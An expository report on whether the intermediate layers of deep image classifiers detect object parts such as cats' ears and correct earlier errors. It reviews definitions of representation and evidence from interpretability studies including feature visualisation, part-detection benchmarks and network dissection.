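# Internal representations in deep networks: do intermediate layers detect object parts and correct earlier errors?

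## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A deep neural network is a chain of simple mathematical functions, called layers, each of which takes the output of the one before. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Engineers train the network on examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and such networks now recognise images, translate text and run chatbots.

A network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough, so it is not obvious why depth should help, though Freiesleben (2023) adds in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that depth is crucial in practice. The usual explanation is based on what the middle layers compute. In a standard version, from *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), the network breaks one complicated mapping into a series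 of simple nested ones, and the hidden layers extract increasingly abstract features from the data.

The explanation can be illustrated with photographs of cats. Some intermediate layers would detect parts, such as a cat's ears. Others would correct earlier mistakes. For example, if an early cat detector fits short-haired cats too closely, a later layer would compensate for its failures on long-haired ones. The example is hypothetical, and most of its terms ("detect", "correct", "fits too closely") need definitions before anyone can test it.

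### How a layered network computes

Take a classifier that receives a photograph and outputs the probability that it shows a cat. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is to the network a list of 784 numbers. Write x for that list. A network with L layers computes

f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …)

Each of f_1, f_2 and so on is an intermediate function, which maps the input of one layer to its output. A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. A first layer of 100 units on 784 pixels has 78,400 weights and 100 biases, and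 it turns the photograph into a list of 100 activations. Without the nonlinear function, two consecutive layers would amount to two matrix multiplications, which can be combined into one, so adding layers would not expand what the network can compute.

Classification can also be described geometrically. Every possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* describes training as adjusting the parameters until the network has a boundary around the complicated region where the cat pictures lie. With rectified linear units, that boundary consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, so Freeborn calls networks, taken literally, sophisticated curve fitters. This description is accurate and complete without mentioning ears, so anyone who says that a network detects ears is adding something to it.

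Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Rosar Kos Lassance (2020), in *Graphs for deep learning representations*, describes this as two constraints on the layer, which must share its weights across positions and treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. A 3 by 3 filter on a grey image has nine weights and a bias, and its output is a map with one activation per position. If a cat in the image moves ten pixels to the left, the high values in the map move with it. In this report, "unit" means either a single hidden neuron or a single filter. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the original image, and the patch grows with every further layer. Early filters therefore cover too small a patch to detect a whole ear in a large photograph, however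 the network is trained. Later filters cover a large enough patch, but that alone doesn't show that they detect ears.

Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Layer l then computes a_l = a_(l−1) + g_l(a_(l−1)), where a_l stands for the activations after layer l and g_l for the increment that the layer adds. After three such layers, the activations are the starting values plus three increments. A later increment could correct an error by cancelling part of an earlier one, but residual connections don't require increments to cancel.

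Training sets the weights. For each photograph the training algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the label. A common loss for a cat photograph is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to "cat": 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 2.3 if p is 0.1. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction for a weight in the first layer of a three-layer network, the algorithm multiplies derivatives backwards along the chain:

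∂Loss/∂W_1 = ∂Loss/∂a_3 · ∂a_3/∂a_2 · ∂a_2/∂a_1 · ∂a_1/∂W_1

This procedure is called backpropagation. The label "cat" appears only in the formula's leftmost factor, at the output. The formula includes no separate target for the first layer's activations and no label for ears.

### Where the part hierarchy comes from

The idea that recognition proceeds through parts is older than any of these methods. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a pattern recogniser with four levels of components, which he called demons. The lowest level stores the data and passes it to computational demons, which perform calculations on it. For the letter R, these calculations might test for a closed curve, a long upright stroke and a short slanted one. At the next level, there is one cognitive demon for each pattern, and each combines the results into a single number, its "shriek". A decision demon then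 selects the pattern with the loudest shriek.

Selfridge introduced the computational level to avoid duplicate calculations. In a simpler design, each cognitive demon did all its own calculations, many of them the same as its neighbours', so he moved the common ones into a shared level below. An ear detector would save calculations in the same way in a network that has to recognise cats, foxes and rabbits. On this reasoning, a "part" is any calculation that several detectors have in common, whether or not it corresponds to something with a name.

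Backpropagation let the training data determine the shared calculations. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, traces the method to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), whose paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, already used the word "representations" in its title. Even some of the people who developed hidden units left open whether individual units were meaningful. Duede quotes another 1986 text in which Rumelhart and colleagues write that units may correspond to conceptual primitives "or they may have no particular meaning as individuals".

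By 2015, when LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published their review *Deep learning* in *Nature*, the hierarchy had become the field's standard description. They wrote of "multiple levels of representation", each slightly more abstract than the one below. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), which opposes this way of talking, points out that from its first paragraph the review describes machines as discovering the representations they need. Rosar Kos Lassance repeats a common reading of pictures made from trained networks, in which edges and corners appear at the second layer and whole objects at the fifth. In 1959, Selfridge could guarantee his levels because he designed and built them. By 2015 the levels were a claim about what training produces, which could be false.

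### Detecting parts and correcting errors

The cat story combines two claims. The first, part detection, is that some units or combinations of units between the pixels and the output are active when a part such as an ear is present and inactive otherwise. The second, error correction, is that an intermediate answer is wrong and a later layer then moves it towards the right one.

A network could detect parts without correcting errors. For example, its second layer might have perfect detectors for ears, whiskers and paws, and its third layer might add up the detectors' activations and output "cat" if the total passes a threshold. The second layer doesn't classify the image as a cat or not a cat, so there is no earlier classification error for the third layer to correct.

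A network could also correct earlier errors without detecting parts. Freiesleben lists the kinds of feature a classifier for sweaters and shoes might rely on: the shape that defines the object, cues that people also use (shoelaces), cues that people do not use (a texture typical of knitwear), and accidents of the dataset such as the background. He also mentions a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Suppose a cat classifier relies on fur texture alone. Halfway through the network, the evidence might favour "dog" for a Persian cat. Four layers later, after the network has combined texture from a wider area, the evidence might favour "cat". The network would have corrected an error, even if none of its units responded to an ear or any other part.

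The two claims therefore need separate evidence. Finding a unit that detects ears doesn't show that later layers correct earlier errors, nor does an improvement in intermediate answers with depth show that the network detects parts.

### What it would mean for an early layer to overfit

It is hard to say what would make the claim "an early layer overfits to short-haired cats" true. In Freeborn's account, a system overfits when it learns noise in its training data and so performs badly on new data. Testing for this means comparing the system's error rates on the two sets of data. Calculating an error rate requires a function that gives answers and labels to compare them with. The whole classifier has both, but the first layer has neither, because it outputs a list of 100 numbers and nobody has specified what those numbers should be.

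The sentence could be shorthand for the claim that the whole trained model fails on long-haired cats because of its early weights. Or it could be about a readout, a small classifier that a researcher attaches to an intermediate layer to see what answer can be obtained there. A readout has its own weights, labels and training photographs, so it can overfit, and a failure on Persian cats may come from the readout rather than the layer. One way to check is to fit a new readout to the same activations with more long-haired cats among the examples. If the failures disappear, the layer already contained the information.

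People may also mean the weaker claim that some early units are active only for short fur. This is selectivity rather than an error, because the same layer can also have units for long fur and so represent both kinds of cat well.

The term "overfitting" is ambiguous even when applied to the whole model. Suppose the training set has 950 short-haired cats and 50 long-haired ones, and the model recognises all of the short-haired cats but only half of the long-haired ones. Its accuracy on cats is 97.5 per cent. If it does equally well on new photographs with the same proportions, it is not overfitting by the textbook definition, even though it still misses half of the long-haired cats. The cat example therefore calls for a narrower term, overfitting to a subgroup, where a subgroup is any recognisable subset of a class. A model overfits in this sense when it relies on properties of the subgroups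 common in training and fails on the rest of the class. Detecting this failure requires computing accuracy for each subgroup separately.

### Three meanings of correction

"A later layer corrects the mistake" has at least three meanings, and it helps to give them names.

Revision happens within a single pass, while the weights stay fixed. For example, when a network processes a photograph of a cat, the answer available at layer 3 might be "not a cat" and the answer at layer 8 "cat". This is correction in the strict sense, because a later layer changes a wrong answer. To observe it, a researcher needs readouts at both layers and has to be sure that the difference comes from the layers, not from one readout being better than the other.

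Pooling depends on how units are connected. Let s be the activation of a detector for short-haired cats and l that of a detector for long-haired cats, each 1 for its own kind and 0 for everything else. A later unit that computes max(0, s + l − 0.5) outputs 0.5 for a tabby, 0.5 for a Persian and 0 for a teapot. It detects both kinds of cat, although each of its inputs detects only one. The short-hair detector made mistakes only if we read it as a detector of all cats. As a detector of short-haired cats it was right every time, so the later unit had no error to correct. Of the three meanings, pooling probably fits the cat story best, but it is also the one for which "mistake" is the least apt word.

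Retraining corrects errors over time by changing the weights. If the loss on a Persian cat is high, gradient descent adjusts the weights, including those of the early layers. The early detector may then no longer be narrow, so no later layer has to compensate for it. This kind of correction happens in every network that learns, so it cannot explain what is special about depth. Some training procedures, such as cascade-correlation and boosting, fit each new component to the errors left by earlier ones, but ordinary backpropagation adjusts all layers together to reduce a single loss.

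Revision, pooling and retraining are easy to confuse because each ends with a network that recognises Persians. Testing for revision requires readouts from different layers of a fixed network, testing for pooling requires the weights between particular units, and testing for retraining requires copies of the network saved at successive stages of training.

### When an activation represents ears

People who say that a unit detects ears usually also say that it represents them, which is a stronger claim than saying it responds to them. In machine learning, however, the word "represents" often means very little. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) notes a usage in which any internal state of a network counts as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that a term covering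 every causal intermediary is vacuous. Under that usage, a network with random weights has representations at every layer, just as a cat classifier does.

Harding proposes a more demanding standard. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into the output. She sets three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property. Her examples come from language, but the criteria also apply to object parts such as ears.

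The information test checks whether the activations carry information about ears. The standard measure is mutual information, H(ear) − H(ear | activation), which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether an ear is present. If half of all photographs contain an ear, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A unit that is active for 90 per cent of photographs with ears and 10 per cent of those without reduces it by 0.53 bits. In practice, researchers train a linear readout, called a probe, and measure its accuracy.

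Passing this test means little by itself. Processing cannot add information about the input, so the pixels hold at least as much information about ears as any layer computed from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this argument to language models and concludes that their word representations contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can extract that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that a successful probe may be detecting information left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use.

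The use test therefore checks whether later layers use the information about ears to produce the output. Probing alone cannot settle this, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, and gives the example of a probe that separates activity caused by cat pictures from activity caused by other pictures. In experiments reported in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered linguistic properties from models that could not have used those properties for their task. To test for use, a researcher has to remove the information about ears, leave the rest of the activation as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. Leaving the rest unchanged is the difficult part, and if the intervention also damages the information about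 whiskers, a worse output does not show that the network used the information about ears.

A network trained on transcripts of Othello games provides an example of a positive result. Researchers can use probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to encode a white tile instead of a black one on a certain square, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile there. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* treats this result as stronger evidence than the probe alone.

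The error test is the strictest, because it requires that the activation can be wrong about ears. Suppose a dog wears a pointed paper hat, the supposed ear unit becomes active, and the network outputs "cat". If the unit represents ears, it has misrepresented the hat as an ear, and this explains the failure. An experimenter could check this explanation by setting the activation to the value it has when no ear is present, which should change the output to "not a cat". The test requires more than carrying information, since on some accounts information cannot be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that an ear is present only if an ear is present.

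Yetman accepts versions of the tests for information and use but rejects the requirement that a representation be capable of error. His counterexample is a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so inaccuracy alone does not explain failure. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. One could perhaps follow Yetman if the claim were only about part detection. But the claim that later layers correct earlier errors does need the capacity for error, because if nothing at layer 3 can be wrong about ears, no later layer can correct an error about ears.

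A further difficulty, which experiments do not entirely remove, is that the unit that responds to the paper hat may never have been an ear detector. It may detect pointed triangles, in which case its response was correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the general question of what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Without some independent reason to say what a unit is for, a researcher can always redescribe its mistakes as successes at something else, as when the failed cat detector was redescribed as a faultless detector of short-haired cats.

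### Does a layered network have layered representations?

Duede denies that we can infer from the architecture alone, without testing, that a network contains a hierarchy of concepts, with edges composed into ears and ears into cats, just because it is a hierarchy of functions. He separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal pattern with identifiable effects on behaviour, and he grants that networks trivially have those. In the relational sense, a representation stands for something in the world, as the variable for mass does in a physical theory. A hierarchy of concepts requires representations in the relational sense, but the architecture establishes only that the network has functional ones.

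Duede argues that composing functions is not the same as composing meanings. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before, so one might say that layer 2 represents layer 1 and layer 3 represents layer 2. But a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a photograph of a painting. Information about the orchard may survive into the photograph, and even through several more rounds of copying, without making any particular layer a representation of trees. Duede also doubts that the information reliably survives. He takes adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them, as evidence that signals do not pass reliably through the layers.

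Duede gives a clear example from materials science. Jha and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of compounds. They reported that its first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers reflected interactions between elements. They took this as evidence that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to prove, namely that the layers have contents of this kind at all.

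This seems decisive against the argument from architecture. An untrained network has the same layered form as a trained one, and nobody thinks that its second layer represents ears. But Duede also claims that the available evidence gives no good reason to believe in such contents at all, and this claim is less well supported. He mainly attacks saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that most affect the output, and he is right that they leave too many interpretations open. But his criticism is not mainly about experiments in which someone removes a unit and measures what the network can no longer do.

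Freiesleben, who cites Duede and shares much of his scepticism, offers a way to answer the charge of circularity. By his definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear and if removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Neither condition assumes that the layer has contents, and a network can fail both. For example, he asks whether a classifier gets worse at classifying cats if the unit for cat heads is missing. He judges the evidence for single units to be weak, but his definition also allows the part to be a combination of many units.

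A network could pass such a test without representing concepts that people recognise. Freeborn argues that networks often contain internal models that track real regularities, but that these models are misaligned with the natural variables of the thing they model. A cat classifier might make good use of a quantity that rises with ears, pointed shadows and a certain texture at the edge of fur. A researcher who looked only for ears would find a poor ear detector and miss what the network was computing.

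## What single hidden units respond to

A researcher can find out what a unit responds to by ranking images by how strongly they activate it and inspecting the top-ranked ones, without deciding beforehand whether the unit should detect, say, ears. Most of the early evidence for part detectors came from this kind of inspection. When later researchers measured the same kind of unit over whole datasets, they found far fewer part detectors than one would expect from the top-ranked images.

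### Pictures of what activates a unit

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, inspected an eight-layer network, with five convolutional layers, that they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. For each filter, they took the nine strongest activations on a separate set of photographs and traced each one back to the pixels that had caused it. To do this, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, down to the image. Max pooling has no exact inverse because it keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so they recorded where each largest activation had been and put it back there.

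The reconstructions showed that second-layer filters responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and third-layer filters to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had a filter for dog faces and another for birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole objects such as keyboards. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

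The nine photographs that activate a filter most strongly are a poor guide to how it responds to the rest of the dataset, though. A filter could respond most strongly to nine dog faces and almost as strongly to a thousand things that aren't dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded how the network's activations and output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the activation of the strongest fifth-layer filter fell, and so did the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face covered and a ball still visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". However, the most active unit is not always the one that matters most to the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter responded to text on the car, while the output depended most on the wheel.

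Zeiler and Fergus also masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the activations of a whole layer changed in the same direction. Their score is lower when the changes agree. In layer 5 it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for patches masked at random. This suggests that layer 5 responds somewhat similarly to different dogs' eyes. In layer 7 the difference had almost gone (about 0.069 for face parts against 0.073 for random patches). They thought this might be because the upper layers were separating breeds. Five photographs is a very small sample, and because the score covers all the units in a layer together, it doesn't show that any single unit detects eyes.

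The other common method, feature visualisation, makes a new image instead of searching for existing ones. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits it to Erhan and colleagues. The method starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so as to increase the activation a(x) of the chosen unit:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image and η is a small step size. The update uses the same arithmetic as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to people, so researchers add constraints, for example by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps or by allowing only images that a separate image generator can produce. The final image therefore depends on both the unit and the constraints.

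### How far to trust the pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, a person who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's activation on a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. When the references were images optimised to activate the unit, participants were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the references were ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, included only as a baseline, participants were right 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Experience with such networks made no significant difference.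 Neither did using units that researchers had picked out for their clear pictures, so the published examples were apparently not unusually favourable.

The task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated it with over 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks. For two of the networks, they then made it slightly harder by taking the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell nearly to chance with optimised ones. This is a serious problem for calling a unit an ear detector, because a detector has to respond to ordinary ears as well as the most striking ones.

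In a comparison of nine networks, none of the newer or larger ones had units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest. The units of two more recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), were slightly harder to understand. Pre-training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't raise average interpretability either, although in the networks trained on the larger dataset, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones.

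Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, investigated whether a network processes an optimised image as it processes a photograph. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns while its accuracy hardly changes. They then examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made optimised images for its output units, whose classes are known, and compared the activations these images and photographs caused in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where an optimised "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.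 Because the test used images made for output units, it doesn't directly test pictures made for a supposed ear unit, but the layers with scores near 0 include some in which researchers had reported object parts.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the most and least activating images can reveal. Suppose that a unit's activations range from 0 to 10, and that a researcher knows which image gives 0 and which gives 10. Without further assumptions about the unit, the guess with the smallest worst-case error for a new image is 5, which may still be wrong by as much as 5. This is because two units can have the same perfect cat's ear as their most activating image, even if one also responds to every other ear and the second responds to no other image. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real units are evidently more predictable than that, since Borowski's participants scored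 better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Still, the evidence for a part detector has to come from the unit's behaviour on ordinary images.

### Turning filters into part detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) made that measurement in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used a version of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, that other researchers had trained further to locate objects. For the correct answers they used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with hand-made outlines of object parts. After dropping very small and very rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object.

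Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated every filter as a detector for every part. Each position where the filter's activation is higher than at the neighbouring positions counts as a detection, with the activation as its confidence. The detection's initial location is the square patch of the image that can influence that activation. In the fifth layer this patch covers most of the object, so it is much too large to outline an ear. They therefore fitted a small linear model for each pair of filter and part, which moves and resizes the square to match the part as well as possible. If a filter always responds just below the ear, for example, the model can learn to shift the square upwards.

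A report counts as correct if its box and the true box have a high enough intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The threshold is 0.4. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 4 pixels, they share 60 pixels and cover 140, so the score is 0.43 and the report is correct. With an offset of 5 pixels, the score is 0.33 and the report is a false alarm.

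The final score for each filter and part is average precision (AP). To compute it, one ranks the reports by confidence and, at each newly found true part, notes the share of reports so far that were correct. If there are three ears and the first, third and sixth reports are correct, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average to an AP of about 72%. A filter that responds to every ear but also to many other things gets a low AP, even though its pictures might look convincing.

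Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made their test more lenient in several other ways. They cropped the photographs to the object, so a filter for cat ears was not penalized for also responding to roof gables in the background. They tested on photographs used to train the network. They also combined several filters, because one filter may respond to upright ears and another to folded ones. They chose the filters with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random selections and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones.

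In layer 5, the help with boxes raised the average AP of the best single filter for each part from 6.1 to 19.0. The best combinations also scored higher with depth, averaging 9.6 across the 105 parts in layer 1, 14.4 in layer 2, 19.1 in layer 3, 21.1 in layer 4 and 24.2 in layer 5.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerging in the network if the best combination of layer 5 filters exceeded 30 AP, a threshold they call generous. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. If false alarms are ignored and a combination only has to find more than half of a part's instances, the number rises to 71. The gap means that many filters respond to parts but also often respond to other regions.

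Even the figure of 34 may be too high for large parts, because a fitted box can match a large part even when the filter does not detect it. In layer 1, the best single filter had an AP of 43.1 for a cow's torso and 73.0 for the body of a bottle. Filters in that layer cover 11 by 11 pixels and respond to edges and colours, so they do not detect torsos. But once a photograph is cropped to the cow, a box of the usual size near the middle will often overlap the torso enough to count as correct. A layer-5 score is therefore stronger evidence that a filter detects a part if the layer-1 score for that part is low.

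### A cat's ear and a cat's head

The table gives the AP that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues obtained for cat parts, including the one in the example, with the best single filter in each layer and with the best combination of filters in layer 5.

| Part of the cat | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 5, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
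| Ear | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Paw | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The ear scores rose at every layer, as the usual account of depth would predict, but the best ear detector made from ten filters reached only 20.3, well below the threshold. The head score was much higher. It more than tripled between layer 1 and layer 5, so the fitted boxes cannot explain it. AlexNet thus had a fair detector for cats' heads but a poor one for their ears. Unexpectedly, the best single filter for the eye was in layer 3. Perhaps an eye fits the smaller patches that third-layer filters cover, while fifth-layer filters respond to the face around it.

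One reason for the difference between heads and ears is size. Across the 105 parts, AP correlated at 0.7 with the part's size relative to its object. Horse ears, for instance, scored 6.6 and horse torsos 72.3.

How useful a part is for recognizing the object also seems to matter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and measured how far the network's score for the correct object fell. Parts whose removal lowered the score more tended to have a higher AP (a correlation of 0.65). The head was among the most useful parts for cats. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows mattered most for buses. The researchers suggest that this is because the wheels of buses are often hidden in these photographs.

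Size and usefulness are hard to separate (their correlation was 0.87), because blacking out a large part also removes more of the picture. Usefulness may still have an effect of its own. Bicycle wheels and people's heads have an AP of around 60, even though they take up only about a fifth of the object. The training task also mattered. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as beaches, averaged 18.1 for the same parts in layer 5, against 24.2 for the version trained to locate objects. Size cannot explain this difference, because the parts were the same size in both cases, but the two networks were also trained on different photographs.

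To find out how many filters detect a part, including parts that nobody outlined in the dataset, two annotators looked at all 256 filters in layer 5, one kind of object at a time. For each filter, they saw the ten strongest responses and judged whether at least seven covered the same thing. On average, 7 per cent of the filters, or about 18, responded consistently to a part of the object. Another 3 per cent responded to background such as grass or road, and about 10 per cent to something else, mostly colours, textures, pieces of parts or groups of parts. The annotators could not identify a theme in the rest.

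The annotators recognised 59 of the 105 outlined parts in at least one filter, whereas 34 passed the AP test. They looked at only ten strong responses for each filter and object, so false alarms further down the ranking didn't count. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that the same limitation affected Zeiler and Fergus's results, and this seems the most likely reason part detectors looked so common in 2013.

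Few of AlexNet's filters matched object parts, but the network relied on those that did. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one filter at a time, they found that on average only nine of the 256 contributed markedly to the score of a given kind of object. The annotators had matched 40 per cent of these to a part, compared with 7 per cent of all filters. Switching off the nine together lowered the average score by 48.6 points from 69.2, while switching off all the others instead lowered it by 28.8.

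### Network dissection

Testing filters against hand-made outlines can find only the concepts people have outlined. Network dissection widens the search by comparing every unit with a long list of concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a VGG-16 network, which has 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 1,825 concepts included objects, parts, materials and colours, and a second network marked where each concept appeared in each photograph.

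For every unit they first find the activation that it exceeds at only 1 per cent of all positions in all photographs. The positions above this threshold are the unit's active region. They then compute the overlap with each concept:

IoU = (positions that are active and show the concept) / (positions that are active or show the concept)

This score is again intersection over union, but for regions of any shape instead of boxes. The unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score is at least 4 per cent.

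That threshold sounds low, and how low it is depends on how many positions the concept covers. If heads cover 5 per cent of all positions, even a unit whose active region lies entirely on heads scores only 20 per cent, because the active region is always 1 per cent of positions. A selective unit that responds to only some heads can therefore have a low score. If heads cover 1 per cent of positions, a unit reaches the 4 per cent threshold when only about 8 per cent of its active region lies on heads. A label from network dissection therefore means that the concept fits the unit better than the others on the list, but the unit may also be active where the concept is absent.

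Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one matching unit in each layer. The count for parts peaked in conv5_1, the eleventh of the thirteen convolutional layers, where units matched 25 part classes and 28 object classes. In conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, units matched 22 part classes and 51 object classes. This fits the usual account of depth, in which parts come before wholes, but the evidence is much stronger for objects than for parts. The number of object classes almost doubles between these layers, while the number of part classes falls by only three, which a slightly different threshold might reverse. The counts also show only which layers contain matching units, not whether the object units in conv5_3 receive input from the part units in conv5_1.

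Some units responded to objects that were not labelled in training. One unit in conv5_3 responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and runways. Bau and colleagues tested this unit on ImageNet, which has two classes of aeroplane. A single threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the share of aeroplanes accepted and the share of other images rejected. The researchers also switched units off and found that the network relied on a few of them for each kind of scene.

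### How selective the labelled units are

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) concluded that there are none. They recorded the activations of units in AlexNet's later hidden layers on 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly, and compared several measures of each unit's selectivity.

Gale and colleagues studied a unit that looks like a butterfly detector by one measure but not by others. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 were of monarch butterflies. An earlier study had called a unit an object detector if at least 75 per cent of its top 60 images had something in common, and by that rule this unit is an excellent butterfly detector. But the set contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the top 60 included only 5 per cent of them. The unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 other monarch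 photographs. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, and they report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above it were not of monarchs.

They found the same pattern elsewhere. They took the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in two versions of GoogLeNet and a VGG-16. On average, the units were more active for buses than for other things, but none of the three met the 75 per cent rule. In another experiment, they showed people images optimised for AlexNet's units and asked whether the images had a recognisable object in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for 59 per cent of the output units, but for only 4 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer.

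The disagreement with Bau and colleagues is less about data than it appears. Gale and colleagues use a measure called informedness, which is the share of the class that a unit accepts plus the share of everything else that it rejects, minus 1. This is balanced accuracy on a different scale, so the aeroplane unit's 85.6 per cent corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. The butterfly unit, which Gale and colleagues present as a failure, scored 0.82, so by this measure it is more selective than the aeroplane unit, which Bau and colleagues present as a success.

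The measures differ in how they treat rare classes. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the classes are equally large, and the aeroplane unit makes errors at the same rate on aeroplanes and on other images, it accepts about 84 other images for every aeroplane. Balanced accuracy can still be high, because it gives the two aeroplane classes as much weight as the other 998 together. Which measure is right depends on the claim. The false alarms refute the claim that an active unit means an aeroplane is present. But if the claim is only that the unit supplies evidence that later layers can combine with evidence from other units, an informedness of 0.71 is a good deal of evidence.

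Gale and colleagues' result is also hard to apply to ears, because they tested units against whole classes of object. A unit that responded perfectly to orange and black wings would have failed as a butterfly detector. They say the butterfly unit probably responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. Their study is strong evidence against single-unit detectors for whole objects, but it adds little on parts, for which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found a few fair detectors and many poor ones.

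A poor match can also mean that one word is not enough to describe the unit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended network dissection by searching for the logical combinations of concepts, using "and", "or" and "not", that overlap best with a unit's active region. For example, suppose a unit is active at 100 positions, 40 on ears and 40 on paws, and that ears and paws cover 100 positions each. The overlap score is 40/160, or 25 per cent, for either "ear" or "paw" alone, but 80/220, or 36 per cent, for the combination "ear or paw".

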